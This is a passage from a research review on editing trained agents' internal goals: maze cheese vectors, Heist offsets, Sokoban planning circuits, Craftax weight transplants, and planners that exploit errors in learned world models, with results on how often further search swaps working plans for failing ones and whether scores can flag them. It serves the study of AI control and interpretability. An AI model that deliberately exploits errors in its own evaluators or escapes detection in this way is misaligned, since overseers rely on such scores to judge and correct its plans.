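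To measure the effect over whole mazes, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If that path has *t* steps and the policy gives the correct move at step *i* a probability of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the measure is

*P* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*t*</sub>)<sup>1/*t*</sup>,

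the geometric mean of the probabilities. The root keeps long paths from scoring low merely because they are long. A policy that takes the right step with probability 0.9 everywhere scores 0.9 whether the target is three steps away or thirty.

In 13×13 mazes, editing only channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all open squares, and setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. These measurements used mazes with the cheese removed, so it could not counteract the edits.

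The normalized path probability can be high even when the mouse rarely follows the path without a wrong move, so these numbers are not success rates. For example, if the mouse makes the right move with probability 0.95 at 19 steps of a 20-step path and 0.01 at the remaining junction, it completes the path without a wrong move only 0.4% of the time, but the normalized path probability is 0.76. The measure also penalizes a mouse that wavers before reaching the target. An average of 0.695 therefore supports the claim that the edits pull the mouse toward the target, but gives little information about how often it gets there.

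How well retargeting works also depends on where the target is. After an edit to the seven most effective channels, squares on the route from the bottom left, where the mouse starts, to the top right had a normalized path probability of about 0.9. For squares 25 steps off that route, it was below 0.3. The edit raised this probability above the unedited network's at every distance, but much of the high value near the route comes from the mouse's existing tendency to go that way. Retargeting also worked less well in larger mazes.

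Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese, outside the 11 channels. That seems right, because real cheese changes every activation that depends on it, whereas an edit changes one or eleven and leaves the rest as they would be for an empty square. The paper presents the comparison as heat maps without an average, so the size of the gap is unclear.

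### Adding and subtracting vectors

A broader edit changes all 32,768 activations. The experimenter runs the network twice on one maze with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese and once without. The difference between the two sets of activations is called the cheese vector. Subtracting it at every step made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

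This result is guaranteed at the starting square, because subtracting the difference there gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. It is no longer guaranteed once the mouse moves and the activations change, so the effect in the rest of the maze is a real finding. The effect also isn't a side effect of disturbing the network, because the mouse's behaviour became incoherent when the team added random numbers of similar size instead.

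Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. If the vector represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. The team's explanation is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. If the network already detects the cheese there, strengthening that signal makes no difference.

That explanation also predicts that a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in roughly the same place. The vector did work in other mazes as long as the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, but in a few others it did not, so Mini and colleagues treat "hides the cheese" as a good approximation.

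In a follow-up, Turner built a second vector by altering a maze so that the mouse could reach the extreme top-right square, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector attracted the mouse to the corner in a range of mazes, but subtracting it did not make the mouse avoid the corner. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which surprised the team because the network had not been trained to handle such combinations.

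### When an internal signal changes its meaning

Another follow-up on the same network found channels in its last convolutional layer that seem to represent directions. The mouse goes right when the total activation of channel 73 is high, and up when that of channel 121 is high.

In mazes like those in training, these channels predict the route to the cheese well. Among decision squares where channel 73 had a total above 30, the route to the cheese went right in 98% of cases. When the cheese was outside the training area, it was to the right in only 33% of such cases, and in the other 67%, going right led to the top-right corner. The mouse went right 98% of the time in both sets of mazes.

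If someone had fitted a probe for "the cheese is to the right" to this channel on training mazes, it would have looked almost perfect. On other mazes it would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time, and the mouse would have followed the error. Self-exploitation needs this kind of readout error, although here nothing searched for it and the experimenter found it by moving the cheese.

The error affects how often the mouse finds the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful, setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%.

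The network's concept of cheese may be narrower than a person's. Previous work found that maze agents, given a choice between an object with the right colour and one with the right shape, seem to prefer the colour. To follow this up, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes. They trace the preference to how the agents learn to detect the goal object. An internal channel that tracks the goal in every training maze may therefore be tracking a colour, so the yellow block in the earlier example could score as highly as cheese.

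### An agent with several targets

The maze mouse has to find only the cheese. In Heist, another Procgen game, an agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens a lock, and a gem is behind the last one. To study how an agent switches between targets, researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers on Heist for about 800 million steps.

They found no equivalent of the cheese channels. The network used the same channels for all four objects, at different activation levels. To check whether this resulted from how they divided up the activations, they trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The autoencoders did not produce a separate feature for each object either.

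If the activation level determines the agent's target, shifting that level should change the target. To test this, the researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object at the end of each arm, and added the same constant to every activation in a layer. Without the edit, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. With an offset of +4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time and still navigated well.

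The other targets were harder to reach. An offset of −5.8 in the same layer sent the agent to the red key 52% of the time, and an offset of +0.30 in the second layer sent it there 75% of the time. The best result for the gem was 50%, with an offset in the first layer. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object. A designer would have to find each setting by trial and error, and could do so only for outcomes she can already recognize.

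Activations tracked through whole episodes suggest why the offset works. In some channels, strongly negative values cover the regions that the agent still has to visit. When it collects a key, the values around that key rise toward zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. A positive offset makes the activations at the start of the game resemble those from a later stage, when the blue key is already gone. The researchers have no good explanation for why a negative offset favours the red key.

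They tested the idea by setting the activations to zero over three arms of the cross. The agent went to the remaining arm in every trial, although nothing blocked the other three. When they shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, and editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to get this result every time. The edit therefore marks places rather than giving the agent a goal such as "get the green key", which it would pursue wherever the key was.

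### Has the edit changed a goal or a belief?

These experiments show that a small change to a network's activations can redirect its behaviour fairly predictably, without retraining. It is much less clear what the change alters. A mouse that walks to an empty square after an edit to channel 55 may have acquired a new goal, or it may have the same goal as before but a false belief about where the cheese is.

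Soon after the team first published the maze results, a reader argued that when the cheese moves, the agent's model of the cheese's location ought to change. A channel that follows the cheese would then be at least as likely to encode a belief as a motivation. The team replied that any motivation eventually breaks down into simple operations that are not themselves motivations. On this view, changing the agent's model of the cheese's location is one way to redirect its cheese-seeking. A team member added that different cheese-tracking channels seem to start slightly different computations, each of which promotes cheese-seeking under somewhat different conditions.

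The reader agreed about the breakdown into simple parts but thought the distinction still matters for control. Editing beliefs can send a simple agent to a chosen spot. But if an agent is clever and makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to produce a general type of behaviour, such as petting all the cats in the environment, by editing its beliefs. The team accepted this point and said it did not consider retargeting very practical for advanced AI. It was mainly interested in how training produces motivations.

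Most of the evidence from the maze suggests that the edits change a belief rather than a goal. The mouse tends to ignore an edited location in the parts of the maze where it would ignore real cheese. It usually went to the top right even with activations copied from mazes where the cheese was at the bottom right. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles hiding the cheese, and the vector transfers only between mazes with the cheese in about the same place. The positive offset in Heist can likewise be understood as making the agent falsely believe it already has the blue key, without changing its preferred order.

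The top-right vector is a better candidate for a goal, and Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner. But they computed the vector from a maze with an open path to the corner and one without, so it may only encode that such a path exists.

A belief edit changes the latent state from which the agent predicts the results of its moves, whereas retargeting is supposed to change *c*, the readout that rates those results. An agent with a false belief will fail in ways that look like a faulty world model, and an experimenter couldn't learn from those failures whether *c* has exploitable errors.

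Language models may make it possible to edit goals and beliefs separately. Their attention heads copy information from earlier text. A head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies the values stored where the match is good. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes transplanting queries, keys and values from one run of a model into another. A transplanted query changes what the head looks for, and transplanted keys and values change what it finds. The query may correspond to the goal and the keys and values to the belief, although a query could also depend on what the model takes to be true.

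The maze network has no attention heads, so the test would have to be behavioural. If researchers trained a mouse to avoid cheese, editing its belief about where the cheese is should drive it away from the target square, while editing its goal should still draw it there.

### Edits that leave the normal range

An edit can easily push activations outside the range a network encountered in training. The team set channel 55 to +5.5, which is higher than real cheese produces there, because the larger value steered better. In Heist, the researchers also tried setting one location in one channel to a high value. Many of these patches redirected the agent, but most of the successful ones required values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of that channel's normal activation.

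If an edit works only with activation values outside the normal range, it shows that the weights allow the behaviour, but not that the network ordinarily chooses its target this way. The Heist researchers make this point about their own patches and offsets, and they put more weight on the zeroing experiment because zero is within the normal range. Even zeroing creates an unusual combination, since the edited activations look as if the agent had dealt with three arms of the maze while the picture still shows an object in each of them. Resampling has a milder version of the same problem, because every value comes from a real maze but no real maze would produce them together.

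Adding ten times the top-right vector left the mouse's behaviour roughly reasonable, but adding a random vector of ordinary size wrecked it. The distance an edit moves activations from normal therefore appears to be a poor predictor of the damage it does, at least in this network.

This makes failed edits hard to interpret. The network may have no internal goal to edit, it may store its goal in several places so that the unedited copies override the edit, or the edit may have broken something. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports that steering with probe directions failed on an agent in a survival game, and any of these explanations could apply there.

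*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the information is most likely stored in several places. While the language model GPT-OSS-20B was navigating toward a goal, the experimenters copied in activations from a run where either the agent or the goal was in a different position. They chose cases in which the two runs had no best move in common. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, while copying all the layers always did.

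The copied activations came from real runs of the same model, so their size cannot explain the failures. Patching also does not seem to damage the model by itself, since it never altered the move in 144 control runs where the right move was the same in both situations. The positive result is less informative because replacing the activations at every layer is close to giving the model the other input. It shows that the information is somewhere in the network, but not where. The single-layer tests covered only three layers, so editing one of the others, or a few together, might still work.

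Abnormal activations are a particular problem for a test of self-exploitation. If the edit makes the readout unreliable, the planner may choose bad plans from the start, and the experimenter could mistake damage from the edit for an effect of search. Testing the edited agent with a very small search budget would help separate the two, because damage from the edit should show up there too.

### Why these edits cannot reveal self-exploitation

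The experimenter chose an empty square and wrote a high value into channel 55 at that location, so the channel registered cheese there and the mouse walked to that square. This resembles self-exploitation, but no search selected the error from among other options.

The studies described here vary the size of an edit, the number of channels, the target square or the size of the maze, but none varies how hard the agent optimizes. Each edited network runs the same fixed calculation at every step, so the studies don't show how real success changes with search budget.

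The target also leaves a planner little to exploit. A 13×13 Procgen maze has only 97 open squares, with exactly one shortest path to each, so a program could check every possible destination in an instant. The simulator records whether the mouse is at a given square, and there are no borderline cases. The network's cheese detection could have borderline cases, for example if it relies on colour, but to find them an experimenter would have to let the mouse choose among objects or arrangements that training never included.

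The maze experiments supply a concept readout (channel 55) and an independent check (the simulator's record). They lack a procedure that uses the readout to compare many candidate plans, in an agent that can be shown to choose its moves by comparing plans.

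## Experiments that check whether an agent plans at all

Edits can steer a maze mouse even if it has learned only a fixed response to each situation, such as turning right at a junction when there is cheese on the right. Such a mouse never compares plans, so it has no search that could exploit a faulty readout. A test of self-exploitation therefore needs evidence, other than successful steering, that the agent searches. The most detailed evidence of search inside a trained network comes from agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

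### A network that plays better when it waits

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an 8×8 playable area.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games called the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory consists of channels, each with one number per square of the board. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Its training was model-free, meaning the network was rewarded for good play but was not given a world model or a planner. Even so, the DRC solved more levels when the experimenters gave it thinking steps, which are pauses at the start of a level when the agent stays still and the network processes the same picture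 repeatedly. Guez and colleagues took this improvement as a sign of planning.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC with 1.29 million parameters for 2 billion steps. They report that six thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate drops slightly beyond 16 steps. A later paper by an overlapping team gives the same 4.7% for ten repetitions of the opening picture, so the exact number of steps behind this gain is uncertain. In levels that the network solves only with thinking steps, going without them leads it to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the remaining boxes.

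The trained agent also gains time to think on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them near the start. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they retrained the network with a "stay put" action that carried a smaller penalty, it used that action in place of many of the cycles.

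Better play after a pause is only behavioural evidence. The extra ticks might let a complicated reflex settle, so the improvement does not imply that the network stores an explicit goal that someone could replace.

### Comparing a probe with the raw input

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for evidence of planning inside a DRC. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They first looked for two concepts at each square of the board. One is whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction. The other is whether the agent will push a box off the square again, and in which direction. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only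 after an episode had ended.

Their probes were linear, and each took as input only one layer's 32 activations for one square. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes of the same kind on the raw observation, because a probe could score well using only what is visible in the picture. For example, it could learn that nobody ever pushes a box off a wall square. If a probe on the activations does better than its baseline, the extra accuracy must come from something the network computed. The probes on the activations did far better for both concepts at all three layers.

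Letting the probes see a 3×3 patch of squares improved the baseline a lot but barely improved the probes trained on the network's activations. The network apparently stores information about each square's future at the matching position in its memory.

The baseline test also requires a simple probe, because a large one might solve part of the puzzle itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes a related precaution when decoding a language model's planned route through a grid. Its decoder outputs all the moves at once, which gives it less opportunity to plan the route itself than outputting them one by one would.

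Beating the baseline does not prove that an agent searches. If the network stored a fixed rule for each square, such as "push any box here to the right", a probe could read future pushes off those rules even though the network had not compared any options. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, and a probe predicted its future box movements about as well as the DRC's (an F1 score of 84.5% against 86.4%, though on different sets of levels). F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. The ResNet cannot use thinking steps, so a probe can read a plan from a network without the kind of extended computation seen in the DRC.

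Changes in the agent's plan during the pauses are better evidence. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in 1,000 episodes. The plan they decoded moved closer to the agent's eventual behaviour over those ticks. In individual levels, they saw the network drop a route that turned out to be blocked, or reassign boxes to different targets. Across snapshots from early training, the probes' scores rose with the number of extra levels the agent could solve after a pause.

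### Editing the plan

To test whether the decoded plans cause the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, its vector for the direction that follows it. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels where the routes were for the agent and 200 where they were for a box, and compared the results with those from random vectors of similar size.

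| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vector | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, probe vector | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one random vector to the next, so the contrast is clearer in some cells than in others. It is weakest for the box edits at layer 1.

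The levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult standard levels, using thousands of separate decisions. They edited the activations just enough to change a probe's output, then checked whether the agent's move changed to match. The edited network tends not to follow edits that would obviously lock the level, so they also reported a best case, which counts an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions works.

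| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edit changes the move, average | Edit changes the move, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last row is the weakest result, yet it matters most for retargeting this agent because the next target is the nearest thing here to a goal. The network holds a plan that experimenters can overwrite, but they have not found a comparable way to change what the plan is supposed to achieve.

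The agent's behaviour after an edit also suggests that the edit did not change its goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, in most cases it formed a better plan and followed that instead, going back to solving the level efficiently. An agent with a new goal would have kept working toward that goal.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025; ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read the plan directly from the network, without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the DRC's hidden state, part of its memory, and classed 59 as path channels. Each path channel corresponds mostly to one direction. A high value at a square in the "right" channel for boxes means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others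 cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right through a square and later push another down through it.

When the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the rate fell by 41.3%.

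Editing the path channels also changed the agent's move more often than editing with the probes did. The rates were 86.3% and 82.5% for box movement, and 53.2% and 20.7% for the agent's own movement. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes giving weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe chosen for retargeting because it predicts well could have the same problem.

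The weights between the channels show how a route forms:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Small filters, the plan extension kernels, lengthen each piece by a square at a time. They work forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the pieces meet. Other filters handle turns, but the ones for straight lines are stronger, so a route turns mainly when it cannot go on.
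3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same filters carry those values back along a blocked piece and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher activation wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step on a 20×20 level where the route from the target first runs into a dead end. Normally the network backs out and finds the way round. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the dead-end route and joined the two halves of its plan straight through the wall. In a larger sample from 512 levels, forcing the negative square to be positive preserved the neighbouring part of the plan in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also have other uses,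 which may explain the lower figure.

The route through the wall is close to an adversarial plan, since the network treats it as valid but the agent cannot follow it. It comes from a forecast error in the part of the network that represents which moves are possible. However, the experimenters planted this error, rather than the search finding it.

The researchers found extension kernels and path channels in four other networks that they trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. However, they could not label 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

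### Whether this counts as search

Researchers studying the DRC in Sokoban have disagreed about whether its planning counts as search. Bush and colleagues say it strongly resembles a parallel search from both ends. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this explicitly. They looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, and the number of thinking steps the DRC needed on a level was only weakly related to how much work the level took for A*, a standard search algorithm. By 2025 Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues were more confident in the other direction, and presented the DRC as an existing example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal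 optimization.

The evidence about the mechanism indicates that the network extends several partial routes, discards blocked ones and selects among the rest, so it does more than look up stored responses. But it selects mainly by which route connects first and most strongly, and there is no sign that it forecasts the finished board for each route and rates the result.

Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a shorter route is better, and the agent usually takes it. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network prefers a route it can finish building soon. This normally leads it to the shorter route, because the filters extend every route at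 the same speed.

Here an internal score differs from what training rewarded, which is half of what self-exploitation requires. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign because the agent still solves the level. As before, though, the experimenters set the unusual state by hand.

The DRC would also be hard to use in a test that varies the search budget. The budget would be the number of thinking steps, but once the network completes a route for a box, it strengthens that route and deletes the alternatives. Extra steps therefore let it finish longer routes without necessarily comparing more of them. A maximum of about 16 steps is also short for finding rare errors.

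### Redirecting an agent in Craftax

*Searching for Goals* had the opposite aim, to produce an agent whose goal could be changed. The author chose Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft where an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The game has many possible goals, and the author hoped that its long chains of achievements would encourage planning that could be directed at different goals. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 5 million parameters, and was trained model-free for 1 billion steps.

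The first attempt used probes for the goals the agent might be pursuing. They were accurate, but so were baseline probes on the raw observation, because the surroundings and the inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. *Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals internally.

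A tie with the baseline supports that reading, but less strongly than it may seem to, because an agent that worked out its goal from its surroundings and stored it would also tie whenever the surroundings reveal the goal. The test is informative when two goals are equally sensible and only the agent's internal state could determine which one it pursues.

In the second attempt, the author edited the weights. The author trained copies of the trained agent for another 50 million steps, each under a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, with a strong penalty on changing the weights. The author then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent score as well on the new objective as the fully retrained copy. With 50,000 transplanted weights, agents set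 out to craft torches, build bridges over water or hunt cows.

This is by far the more successful of the two redirections, but it is only partly retargeting in Wentworth's sense, because someone has to retrain a copy for each new goal before anything can be transplanted. The result shows that the change made by retraining is small and easy to move, but it doesn't give a designer a way to insert a goal without training a copy on it first.

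The author similarly describes the agent as having "retargetable goal-conditioned reflexes" but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. On this view, the agent has many learned responses tied to particular goals, such as approaching a cow when one is near, and the transplant strengthens some of them. Separate sets of weights seem to serve separate goals, so there is no common mechanism to redirect toward an arbitrary goal. The author considers the weight results inconclusive about whether they reveal any stored goal, and suggests that agents built on language models might be easier to redirect because their training text covers almost any goal someone might choose.

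The reflex interpretation fits the results, but no experiment in the study establishes it directly. The study's probes looked only for goals, whereas the Sokoban probes looked for sequences of future actions. An agent could plan a few moves ahead and still keep its goals spread through its weights. To settle this, one could probe the agent for its future positions against the same baseline, then check whether it drops a planned route when a wall blocks it.

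### Search without a changeable goal

Neither line of work offers a good agent for this experiment. The evidence of internal search is strongest for the DRC, but *Searching for Goals* judges retargeting infeasible in Sokoban, the DRC's environment. Sokoban has one kind of goal, boxes on targets, and training never gave the network a reason to represent any other. An experimenter could try to make the network represent a target on an empty floor square, and the backward search might start from there. But, like writing cheese into channel 55 of the maze network, this would look more like giving the network a false belief than a new goal. The agents in Craftax and in the maze are easier to redirect, but the evidence that they search is weak.

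The gap exists partly because of what researchers have chosen to measure. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) restates the Sokoban findings as eight criteria for emergent planning. Four concern probing, such as whether a probe can recover the consequences of several future steps and beat a suitable baseline. The other four concern how plans form, such as whether the agent refines them over ticks and extends several at once. An agent could meet all eight without having a goal that anyone can change. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* instead tries to find the part of an agent that sets the goal of its search, and so assumes that the agent has one.

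Research from 2026 has narrowed the gap without closing it. The path-channel paper explains the search in more detail than before, but its edits leave the goal unchanged. They change routes, or scale up the extension kernels so that the network can handle larger boards. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, train agents that receive a commanded goal and learn about every goal from each piece of experience. Changing the command is enough to redirect such an agent, but it could be following commands through a separate reflex for each goal.

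A goal-conditioned agent trained on a game like Sokoban, where some mistakes can't be undone, might both search and have a replaceable target, and the existing probes and path edits could test whether it searches. Until someone builds such an agent, the surest way to get a search with a replaceable target is to write the planner by hand and run it on a learned world model. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) did this, and changing only the target let the same planners reach goals they had otherwise missed.

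## Experiments with planners that search inside a learned world model

Researchers saw agents exploit learned world models years before the current debate about retargeting. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a controller to dodge fireballs in the game Doom for up to 2,100 time steps, entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing at all. In the most predictable version of the imitation, it survived 2,086 steps, but in the real game it survived only 193, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber trained it in a more random version, it survived 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, found similar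 behaviour in planners and described planning as "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In one example, they planned the control of a simulated chemical reactor, but the reactor's behaviour differed greatly from the forecast and its pressure exceeded the limit.

Experiments with latent world models, which predict latent states instead of pictures or scores, come closer to retargeting. The planner's goal is a picture of the desired outcome, so changing the picture changes the goal without retraining.

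### The cross-entropy method

The most common search for these models is the cross-entropy method (CEM). In a typical setup, a plan has 25 actions, and the world model forecasts one latent state for every block of five. The search then works as follows:

1. The encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into a latent state, processes a picture of the current situation and a picture of the goal.
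2. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
3. The world model forecasts the latent state at the end of each sequence.
4. The planner gives each sequence a predicted cost, the squared distance between the forecast and the latent state of the goal picture. A low cost is good.
5. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and resets the distribution's mean and spread to match them.
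6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has completed 30 rounds, then returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan.

In the earlier notation, the readout is *c*(*s*) = −‖*s* − *g*‖², where *s* is a predicted latent state and *g* is the latent state of the goal picture.

The search scores 9,000 candidates in total, but it optimizes harder than best-of-*n* sampling with 9,000 candidates would. Each round samples near the previous round's best candidates, so later rounds score plans that the first distribution would almost never produce. An experimenter can therefore raise the search budget by adding rounds.

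### Success that peaks and then falls

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran one CEM search per problem. After every round of the search, they executed the current plan, always from the same starting state. Most evaluations instead let the agent replan and report only whether it eventually reached the goal.

Tian and colleagues used world models that other teams had released. In one of their tasks, Wall, an agent must get through a door between two rooms. The model for Wall comes from *DINO-WM* (2024), which trains a predictor on top of a fixed, pretrained image network. That paper shows the frames its model predicted for selected plans next to the frames the environment produced. Tian and colleagues made this comparison systematically on 148 Wall problems. They also tested LeWorldModel (LeWM), which learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels, on 200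 problems each from Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and TwoRoom, another navigation task.

| Task | Success at the best round | After 30 rounds | After 60 rounds | After 30 rounds with 900 candidates each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 28% | 45% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 64% | 59% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 75% | 76% |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 rounds and then fell, while the predicted cost kept falling. Success also declined on Cube and TwoRoom, but only by eight and six problems, and choosing the best round after seeing the results slightly exaggerates any later decline. The decline on Wall is too large to explain that way, and it continued as the search ran to 60 rounds. Tripling the number of candidates per round made no significant difference on any of the three tasks, so the number of rounds matters more than the total number of candidates.

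Tian and colleagues also computed a true cost, which applies the same distance formula to the picture the simulator actually reached. Both costs use the same readout, so the gap between them measures the forecast error, which is the first bracket of the decomposition given earlier. Over the search, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks, while the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose.

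The search increasingly selected forecast errors, as the theory of rare, large errors predicts. To measure this, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10 on Wall, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% as large as the predicted difference. At round 20, it was only 44% as large.

### The adversarial rate

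The success rate after each round doesn't distinguish between problems where the planner never finds a working plan and problems where it finds one but replaces it with a worse one. Tian and colleagues measure the second kind of failure with the adversarial rate. For each problem, they let a single search of normal length run to the end and try out, in the simulator, the plan it had reached at each round. The adversarial rate is the share of problems solved by at least one of these plans that the final plan fails.

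With CEM on Wall, the search found a working plan in at least one round for 122 of the 148 problems (82%). The final plan failed on 64 of those 122, which gives an adversarial rate of 52%. No single round's plans worked on more than 56% of the problems.

The table gives results for all thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner that the team tested. JEPA-WM is a third released world model. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) is another sampling planner, which averages its candidates, giving more weight to the better ones.

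| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved in some round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI on DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM on DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM on LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI on JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI on LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM on LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM on JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
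| PushT | CEM on LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM on LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI on LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM on JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM on DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM on DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The rate depends on the combination, not on the model or the planner alone. The CEM planner, run on the DINO-WM model, lost more than half of the problems it had solved on Wall but none on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The two zero rates come from about 50 problems each, so the true rates could be as high as about 6%.

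A planner gets up to 30 attempts at each problem, so some early successes may be luck, and losing one of those would not show that the model misled the search. To check whether luck explained the losses, Tian and colleagues compared the predicted cost of the failing plan with that of the earlier, working one. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost in every case where they could make the comparison, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube, so the model ranked it above the working plan.

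The adversarial rate also ignores the 26 Wall problems that no round's plan solved, although the model may have rated the final plan as successful in some of them. The rate therefore measures how often further search replaces a successful plan with a failing one, not how often a planner's forecast is wrong.

### Why the model could not recognize its own bad plans

If the model could be used to detect that adversarial plans were unusual, a designer could reject them. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved at some round and tested whether various scores could distinguish the later plans that still worked from those that no longer did. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

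| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other scores for off-distribution states | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

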